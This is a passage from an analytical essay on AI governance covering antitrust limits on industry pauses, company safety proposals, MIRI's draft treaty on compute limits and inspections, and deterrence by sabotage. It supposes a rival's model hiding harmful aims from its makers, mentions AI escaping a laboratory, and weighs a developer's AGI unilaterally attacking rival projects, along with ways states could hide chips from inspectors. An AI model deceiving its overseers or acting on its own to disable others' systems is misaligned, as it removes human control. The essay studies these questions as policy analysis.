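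A company that pauses alone mostly changes which company leads. Each company may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every laboratory to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead concludes that a pause is useful only if it is collective and each company can check that the others have paused.

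Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means that a good motive is no defence. A pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as illegal *per se* too.

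Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once somebody has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions:

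- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but also nothing to hold anyone to the pause.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, it has a better defence. One company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, they risk per se illegality.

The parts of a pact between companies that would make it work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help a prosecutor prove that it exists. A company that loses in court may have to pay three times the damage it caused. Federal officials can't fully protect a company from such cases, because private parties and state attorneys general can bring their own.

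### Amodei's request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek similar coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

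Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, not to halt. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes his view that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Since laws take time to pass, he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime.

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Amodei as writing that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and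 Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks.

Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because talking about safety is much less legally risky than agreeing on a pace. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but says it probably doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A developer could therefore probably warn its competitors about a dangerous training method today, but could not safely promise to delay its own model if they delayed theirs.

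Several antitrust specialists think AI companies could reduce their legal risk by describing their plans differently. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the laboratories had created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down. They could instead have announced joint work on safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes an agreement to slow down collectively from an agreement to invest in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research agreement is easier to defend, but it lets every company keep developing AI as fast as it wants.

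David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law already protects such agreements. The economic argument seems reasonable, since people killed in a catastrophe would no longer buy anything. But a company would be relying on a judge to accept the forecast of catastrophe, and its competitors could present experts who disagree.

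Joint standards also carry a risk, because AI companies could agree on a standard they can all easily meet and stop trying to exceed it. The European Commission once fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had collaborated on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

The government could reduce the uncertainty without giving up antitrust law. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to aicentral, had not replaced them by July 2026. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Congress could also create a *safe harbour*, a defined set of activities that the law protects. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing information on cyberattacks. For a pause, Felstead would prefer a statute that requires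 developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, and companies would not be conspiring by obeying it.

None of this had happened by late 2026, and the legal risk had become real. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress.

### Do these pacts protect incumbents?

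Doctorow, a technology columnist, thinks AI companies fear each other rather than their products. In his account, they spend billions on each generation of models and lose customers as soon as a competitor releases something better. They could escape this only by agreeing not to compete, which he calls "incredibly, fantastically illegal" and which would also leave the market open to cheap Chinese models. He suggests the companies could use a frightening story about superintelligence to get permission for such an agreement.

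People with very different politics make similar charges. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center argued in Townhall that a slowdown would freeze the competition and prop up a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

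Doctorow explains why the companies would profit from a pact, but that doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. Lehane, who represents one of the two supposed beneficiaries, said that the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, which also counts against Doctorow's argument. However, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes far beyond a narrow waiver for conversations.

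The charge is especially strong in a debate about direct action, because two or three companies that set the pace for everyone else would have some of an attacker's power over rivals without breaking into their systems. The difference is that an excluded competitor can take the companies to court, and officials can cancel the waiver. These protections are stronger if a public body sets the limits and the companies can't use those limits to discuss prices or divide up customers.

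### Two proposals from November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel that relied much less on agreements between companies. In it he proposes five principles for federal legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
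- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and officials could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and officials could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

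Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in many areas. Companies would remain liable for carelessness even if they had followed the rules.

These principles would close the gap that the EU's law leaves around unreleased models. They would also give a worried developer an official to call who could stop a rival's training run before it finished. But they are only proposals. Sacks had attacked an earlier plan for a federal regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he predicted models would wait in long queues for approval and China would gain an advantage because it would not adopt the same rules.

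Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. The article still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too would want stronger evidence.

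OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if its intelligence went far beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

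OpenAI would measure ability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It has begun to publish its own figures, although competitors could learn from them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check.

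The statement rejects "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". OpenAI would rather see many companies succeed under common standards. This position is nearly the opposite of direct action, and it makes the charter's promise to help a single leader look out of date.

But OpenAI does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed a threshold. It expects laboratories to agree on the standards, while Amodei wants officials to make the final decision. OpenAI's version could start sooner if the laboratories agreed, but it raises the antitrust problem and includes no way to deal with a laboratory that refuses.

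### How the instruments compare

The times below are rough estimates for a case in which the rival resists.

| Instrument | Who can start it | Time before it has an effect | Projects it reaches | Projects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation, market restriction and fines | The European Commission | Months | General-purpose models on the EU market | Models in purely internal development, military projects |
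| State disclosure and audit laws | State officials | Weeks for a report, until 2028 for Illinois audits | Large developers covered by the state's law | Companies with little revenue, most foreign projects |
| Court order | An attorney general, or anyone with a suitable legal claim | Days to months | Known defendants within the court's reach | Foreign and anonymous projects |
| Liability | People the project has harmed | Years | Companies able to pay | Projects without assets, and any that cause extinction |
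| Export controls | The US Commerce Department | Days to impose, often a year or more to weaken a project | Foreign projects that need new chips | Domestic projects, and foreign ones with enough chips |
| Cloud denial | The cloud supplier | Hours to days | Projects that rent computers | Projects with their own data centres |
| Purchase or merger | The developer and a willing seller | Months | Companies whose owners will sell | State projects, and staff who leave |
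| Pressure from customers, insurers and investors | Each of them separately | Weeks to years | Companies that need sales, cover or money | Well-financed projects without a product |
| OpenAI's promise to step aside | OpenAI | Days, if it keeps the promise | OpenAI | Everyone else |
| Agreement to slow down | The leading companies | Months, and longer without legal protection | Companies that sign | Companies that don't sign or that cheat |

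A cloud provider's refusal of service and an emergency court order are the only measures an outsider could realistically start and have take effect within a week. Neither would work against a foreign state project with its own data centre.

### One unsafe rival in four places

Suppose a developer has strong evidence that a rival's next model is hiding harmful aims from its makers. The developer lawfully obtained this evidence from tests of the rival's current model and from a former employee, and independent experts have reproduced the analysis.

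If the rival is a company in California, the developer can take its evidence to the rival in the first week. This is the quickest way to stop the project if the rival's engineers agree. The developer can also tell the state attorney general, the rival's cloud supplier, and any outside evaluators the rival has admitted under the voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September. It may publish the evidence, but the rival could sue if an accusation turned out to be false.

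Within a month, the attorney general could demand documents and ask a judge for an emergency order. The cloud supplier could suspend the rival's account. The developer could also offer its safety methods and staff, and the two companies could test the model together, provided that each kept control of its own release date. Within a year, the developer could try to buy the rival or persuade the legislature to give an official the power to halt training. If the rival owns its data centres and refuses to cooperate, its model may be finished before any of these measures takes effect.

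If the rival is a company in the EU, the developer can send its evidence to the AI Office and the scientific panel in the first week. Within a month, the Commission could request documents and begin to prepare an evaluation. Within a year, it could have the model withdrawn from the European market and fine the company if it refused to comply. The developer has a clearer authority to approach than in California, but its case is weaker if the rival is still training the model and has no plans to sell it. The developer would then have to rely on national authorities, the courts, and the rival's suppliers.

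If the dangerous project belongs to a company in China, the developer's own government has no authority to inspect it. In the first week, the developer can protect its own models from theft and block accounts that seem to be distilling them. It can also give its evidence to its government, which may pass it to Beijing. If the Chinese government believed the evidence, it could stop the company much faster than any foreigner could. But it has an obvious reason to distrust a claim from an American competitor, so tests that Chinese scientists can repeat would help more than a long report.

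The Commerce Department could further restrict the rival's access to chips within a month. That would hardly affect a model already in training. Over a year it might delay the next model, though by then the Chinese government may have treated the restrictions as a hostile act and given the project more money.

One possible case is an anonymous group that has downloaded an open-weight model and is training it further. In the first week, the developer can ask the sites that host the group's work to remove it, and ask cloud companies to check whether the group is a customer. If the group rents computers, one of these companies might find it and close its account. Within a month, police with a court order might identify its members from payment records. If the group uses its own machines and publishes nothing, perhaps nobody will find it.

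Arresting the group doesn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded. Over a year, the developer would probably do more good by helping to repair the software such a model could attack and by persuading companies to test their next models before publishing the weights. If the developer's own AGI attacked the group, it would have the same difficulty as the police, because it would have to find the group or disable every computer the group might use.

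## Agreements and pressure between states

A developer that can't reach a rival abroad has to rely on its government. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, called the government's choice the "rival AI deployment problem". In his scenario, a state has strong evidence of a more than 75 per cent chance that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears for its interests or values. It can accept the deployment, negotiate an agreement before the rival deploys anything, or threaten to harm the rival if it goes ahead.

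Belfield defines deployment as any use that affects the world, including starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI. For simplicity, he assumes that a single AGI appears suddenly, that states control the projects that matter, that some states feel threatened by a rival's AGI, and that they know how far the rival has got. He thinks gradual progress is more likely, but a sudden jump makes the conflict easier to see.

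States often don't know how far a rival has got. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than the United States expected, and Western intelligence agencies missed a large Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States also overestimated the German bomb project and, later, the number of Soviet missiles. A state that underestimates its rival loses the time it needed to negotiate, while one that overestimates its rival may start a conflict over a project that is years from success.

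Great powers seldom accept a threat without resisting. Belfield cites the political scientist Graham Allison, who studied 16 challenges to a dominant power and found that 12 ended in war. But the Soviet Union dissolved without a major war, and the United States did not attack it when only the Americans had nuclear weapons.

A state that threatens its rival can impose sanctions, or sabotage or bomb the rival's AI project. States have used all three methods against Iran's nuclear programme. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a 2015 agreement that limited the programme, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed some of its centrifuges, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its facilities. Belfield expects sanctions and sabotage to delay a determined state but not stop it. After each failure, the threatening state is tempted to try something harsher, which could lead to a war that neither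 side wanted.

An agreement would need two clauses. The first would bar anyone from deploying advanced AI until its makers have shown that it is aligned. Belfield expects wide support for this, since hardly anyone wants a system that would kill even its owners, though states would still have to agree on what counts as proof. The second would define what the AI may be used for. Most governments could accept medical research or cleaner energy, but few would accept an AI that promoted another country's ideology.

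Many uses fall in between. Technology for deflecting asteroids might also serve as a weapon. Belfield notes that even preventing global catastrophes would be controversial, because it could involve surveillance and interference in other countries. A developer that wants its AGI to shut down foreign projects is proposing this kind of use. States that negotiated this clause would therefore have to discuss direct action before anyone had a system able to carry it out.

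Belfield calls an agreement the least bad response mainly because the other two look worse. Major states probably won't accept a rival's AGI, and threats could be catastrophic. His recommendation is weak if agreements don't work either, and he admits that he doesn't know whether states could reassure each other well enough to keep one. He suggests combining the responses, using very careful threats to push a rival back to negotiations.

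### MIRI's draft agreement

Belfield's states start negotiating when a rival is two years from success. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement that would take effect earlier. It is meant to stop AI capabilities from advancing before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. If the agreement worked, no developer would have to choose between acting directly and acting through institutions, because none would have an AGI. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

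The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and could change many of the limits, but any council member could veto a change.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations:

- Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
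- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer has to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, the draft bans training, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.
- Nobody may use more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train an existing model further.

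The ban applies to models trained with more than a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already over the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it, so the draft limits the number of operations used in training instead.

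Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely.

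The table shows why the team chose 16 chips and how soon it expects authorities to find clusters of each size. The training times assume efficient use of the chips.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Target for finding the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
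| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives each state 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The smallest clusters would take up to two years on the team's own schedule, so most members would probably break the agreement unintentionally in its first months. The team says its numbers are guesses that need more study. The two-year figure matters because early violations, even innocent ones, would make members suspicious of each other.

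New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them, and two or three companies dominate the supply of specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Taiwan could take part without formally joining an agreement, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

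Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what they are being used for. The draft allows people to run existing models but not to train large new ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could install slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also use cameras, measure power consumption, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still can't tell what a group of chips is doing, its owner has to turn it off.

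The IAEA has experience with some of these methods and uses more than 1,400 cameras to monitor nuclear sites. A camera can show that nobody has removed a container of uranium, but it can't show what a rack of chips is computing. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors will need continuous physical access at first. They cite an estimate that chips with secure built-in monitoring would take two to five years to develop.

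The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, which will probably be its least popular provision. It includes this ban because better algorithms have reduced the number of operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If this continued for five years, a project that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 40. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff between them, so the team thinks inspectors could interview many of the relevant people and track where they work.

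Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful technology and America's lead, and that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and centralise computers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This is a good argument against letting a company build superintelligence, but it doesn't reduce the danger of giving governments these powers. To protect against misuse, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and international control.

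The draft also rests on a judgement that is now out of date. In August 2025 the team thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do enough AI research to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But Amodei proposes that companies wait before using a new model to improve its successor, which suggests he takes the possibility seriously. If running a model can advance AI research, inspectors also have to monitor what people ask it to do, which the team acknowledges would be much more invasive.

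States would reach the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems, and notify each other before large training runs. Next they would test verification methods and negotiate binding limits. After the agreement took effect, members would work on solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and eventually build it.

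### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think states can restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that a state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Its rivals have a reason to stop it because the state could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone could die if it loses control.

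Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A rival might begin by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. A state that foresees this should decide the bid isn't worth making. To prevent mistakes, they recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear to each other and build data centres far from cities.

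The comparison with nuclear weapons is partly misleading, because under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on what it thinks a rival's AI will soon be able to do. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it could hardly fail to notice. A state acting under MAIM might be wrong about its rival's AI, and it may not know when to act, because AI development has no clear equivalent of a missile launch.

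A defender of MAIM can reply that the biggest projects are hard to hide and that states already spy on each other. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find, and that intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. But satellite images can't show whether a project's engineers have found a better algorithm. States could agree on a warning sign, such as AI systems doing AI research with little human involvement, though they would need people or spies inside the companies to detect it.

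Another objection is that sabotage, like a developer's attack on its rivals' chips, may only delay a project. The reply is that repeated delays may be enough to make a bid for dominance a bad investment. This may be true of a bid that takes years and depends on a few enormous data centres. It is less convincing if better algorithms let the project spread across more sites. An attack also gives the state a strong reason to hide whatever it builds next.

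The most serious danger is that a state would have to carry out its threat against a country with nuclear weapons. China might doubt that the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre and risk a nuclear war. Defenders of MAIM can reply that there are many steps short of bombing, and that a state would take great risks if it expected a rival's AGI to end its independence. But the willingness to take those risks, which would make the threat believable, would also make war more likely.

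MAIM might still help start negotiations, since two states that can sabotage each other could both gain from rules. MAIM also works better if each side knows where the other's chips are. Scher and colleagues say of their own proposal that chips in known locations are easier for states to monitor, and easier to destroy in a crisis.

### When a state uses force under an agreement

MIRI's draft also allows members to use force. A member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The physical effect could be the same as if a developer had acted directly, with outsiders disabling a data centre whose owners may believe they did nothing wrong.

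The state has a better claim to authority than the company would, because members of the agreement consent in advance to Protective Actions against themselves, while a developer's rivals don't consent to being attacked. Members also promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations. But states outside the agreement haven't consented either, and the draft allows members to attack them on the same grounds. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how far the right extends to attacks that haven't happened yet, and many would reject this use of it.

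A state would normally have to give the target some warning. The draft calls for members to try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first, and to appeal to the UN Security Council. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A surprise attack by a developer allows none of these steps, although the surprise is what makes the attack likely to work. The draft makes an exception for emergencies, and a state that wants to attack quickly will probably claim to face one.

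The draft also includes rules meant to limit the attack. The attacker must publish the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it, and may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker must also reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical", which leaves much to its own judgement. A company could promise to follow similar rules, but no other party would have the standing to hold it to them.

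Afterwards, the Executive Council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Its decisions require consensus, which weakens the review because the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The procedure would restrain a smaller member much more than the two most powerful ones. A target attacked by a developer could sue, provided that the developer still obeyed the courts.

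Force under an agreement is easier to justify mainly because the rules exist before the crisis and other states can examine the evidence. These advantages shrink if the attacking state claims an emergency, keeps its evidence secret, or can veto the review. If it does all three, it is acting much like a developer that decides on its own to stop other projects.

### Hidden projects and broken promises

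A government might sign an agreement and secretly keep some of its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. If a Chinese project held back 10,000 of these, the figures in the table imply that it could pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in little more than a day and finish a training run a hundred times larger in about four months.

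The chips would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, before counting the cooling. Inspectors could look for this electricity use, check the power supply of factories such as aluminium smelters, and compare sales records with declared chips. A large project also employs technicians, builders and researchers, some of whom may fear what they are building, and the draft offers informants and their families asylum. Together, these methods give a fair chance of finding a project with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 chips and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

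The team admits that inspectors would also struggle to find a small group working on an entirely different kind of AI, which might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

The draft lets a member request a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. The host country has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. While the United States and China are the Council's only members, either could veto an inspection of its own sites.

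The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and share in everything the technical body learns. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have reason to suspect a serious violation and could take Protective Action without the council's approval. The agreement therefore falls back on something close to MAIM between the two most important powers, though with much better information about where the chips are. The negotiators could avoid this by taking away a country's vote on inspections of its own territory, but both governments would find that hard to accept.

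Belfield's problem of credible commitment is that even a state that keeps its promises now may break them later. Under MIRI's draft, a member that wants to leave has to give 12 months' notice and destroy its large chip clusters or hand them over. It can still be attacked if it later tries to build superintelligence. A state that had decided to race would have little reason to follow this procedure. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

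A state that broke the agreement openly could also move fast, since the draft allows it to keep its monitored data centres. Other members might have only weeks or months to respond. If everyone dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because people benefit from running existing models, and because they expect strong monitoring to give enough warning. Whether it would depends heavily on how many more computing operations it takes to get from current models to a dangerous one, which nobody knows.

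Technology might make states' promises more credible. Belfield suggests copying the locks on American nuclear weapons, which require more than one person's permission before use. Two states could each hold part of the permission for a large training run, so neither could start it alone. MIRI's team suggests switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's AI chips. Either method would make cheating harder. But the switches would also let each country damage the other's economy, so military planners would probably oppose them.

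Belfield also considers a joint international project instead of separate national ones. States that helped run it could see its work from the inside, so they would have less to verify. They would still have to check that nobody had a second project elsewhere.

A state might also refuse to sign, so the draft uses access to AI chips as an incentive. Members could buy chips and run them under supervision, while outsiders could only rent supervised chips in a member's data centres. A state that still refused could face sanctions and, if it tried to build superintelligence, an attack. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress everyone else.

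This is plausible for most countries, because few can make advanced chips or resist pressure from both the United States and China. It is much less plausible for a refusing state with nuclear weapons. The coalition would have some time to win it over. The team estimates that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up, compared with about six months for a Chinese company if only the United States stopped. No incentive in the draft would work if the United States or China refused, because the coalition depends on both.

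### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements in which the two governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Under both statements, the next exchange is due by the end of November 2026.

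The American name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on his term. China's statement still calls the talks an "AI Dialogue".

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. But a government can share its testing methods without letting foreign inspectors test any models. The incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. If an AI escaped from a laboratory in one country, a warning could stop the other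 country from mistaking the AI's behaviour for an attack.

Meanwhile, the dispute over chips got worse on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. MIRI's draft would give China access to chips in return for accepting inspections. Under present policy, the United States withholds chips to stay ahead, so China has nothing to gain by letting inspectors in.

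Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. According to the Chinese account of their meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

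According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi's words about human control in more general terms. The commitment could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it concerns how armies use AI, so a state could honour it and still train a model of any size.

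The two countries have part of the second of MIRI's stages, the communication channel, but little of the first. Their announced commitments include neither a promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure nor advance notice of large training runs. Advance notice would be a modest next step, since a government could give it without admitting inspectors, and a worried rival would no longer have to rely on spies to learn about planned runs.

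As of 21 November, it was unclear whether the exchange planned for that month had taken place. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

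## Whether institutions can act in time

The United States and China can safely negotiate from one summit to the next only while nobody is close to building a dangerous AGI. Once somebody is, institutions have to notice the danger, persuade the people in charge, decide what to do, and enforce the decision, all before a rival can cause a catastrophe. The time they have is the lead time plus any period before the first safe AGI when good evidence of the danger already exists.

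Suppose the four tasks take 30 months altogether and the lead time is six months. If officials start on the day the developer finishes its AGI, they will be two years late. If they work twice as fast, they will still be nine months late. But if they start two years earlier and work at the original pace, they will finish just in time.

Starting early means acting on weaker evidence. Officials who act two years before anyone has an AGI must rely on forecasts and the behaviour of less capable systems, and they have no safe AGI to help them. Persuasion will probably take longer, which uses up some of the time gained.

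A recent American case shows that how quickly an institution seems to act depends on when the count starts. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, to be a Chinese asset. On 23 November, 25 days later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted buyers. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the department's agents had spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Counted from the start of that investigation, the restriction took at least a year.

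### Five years or fifty

Bensinger and Belfield argued about how quickly institutions can act in an online exchange in October 2022. Bensinger expected AI to overtake scientists about as quickly as it had overtaken Go players. In less than a year, the best Go program went from being unable to beat a professional in a standard game to being unbeatable by any person. He allowed that science might take five years instead of one, but called this "a perilous hope".

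Bensinger wrote that most hopes for governance depend on having something more like fifty years. In that time people could live with human-level AGIs, see many accidents, correct their first attempts at regulation, and build agreement among researchers and then among policymakers. He still thought humanity could survive a one-year or five-year scenario, but not by building new institutions over several decades.

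Belfield thought fifty years was too pessimistic, because states had reached arms control agreements in under five. He also expected dangerous AI to come within reach of major states first, then smaller states and large companies, and individuals last. So the major states could first make an agreement, then extend it to stop the technology from spreading, and later regulate companies and individuals. The first step would need only a few signatories and would allow more time for the others.

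Bensinger's one to five years begin when AI matches the best scientists, while Belfield's begin when somebody proposes a treaty. A five-year negotiation would have to start by the time AI reaches that level to finish within Bensinger's five-year scenario, and four years earlier to finish within his one-year scenario.

Belfield compared 2022 to early 1962, when people understood the nuclear danger but had not yet lived through the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the crisis, but did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972. If AI followed the same course, binding limits would take almost a decade even after a frightening accident.

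### How long treaties have taken

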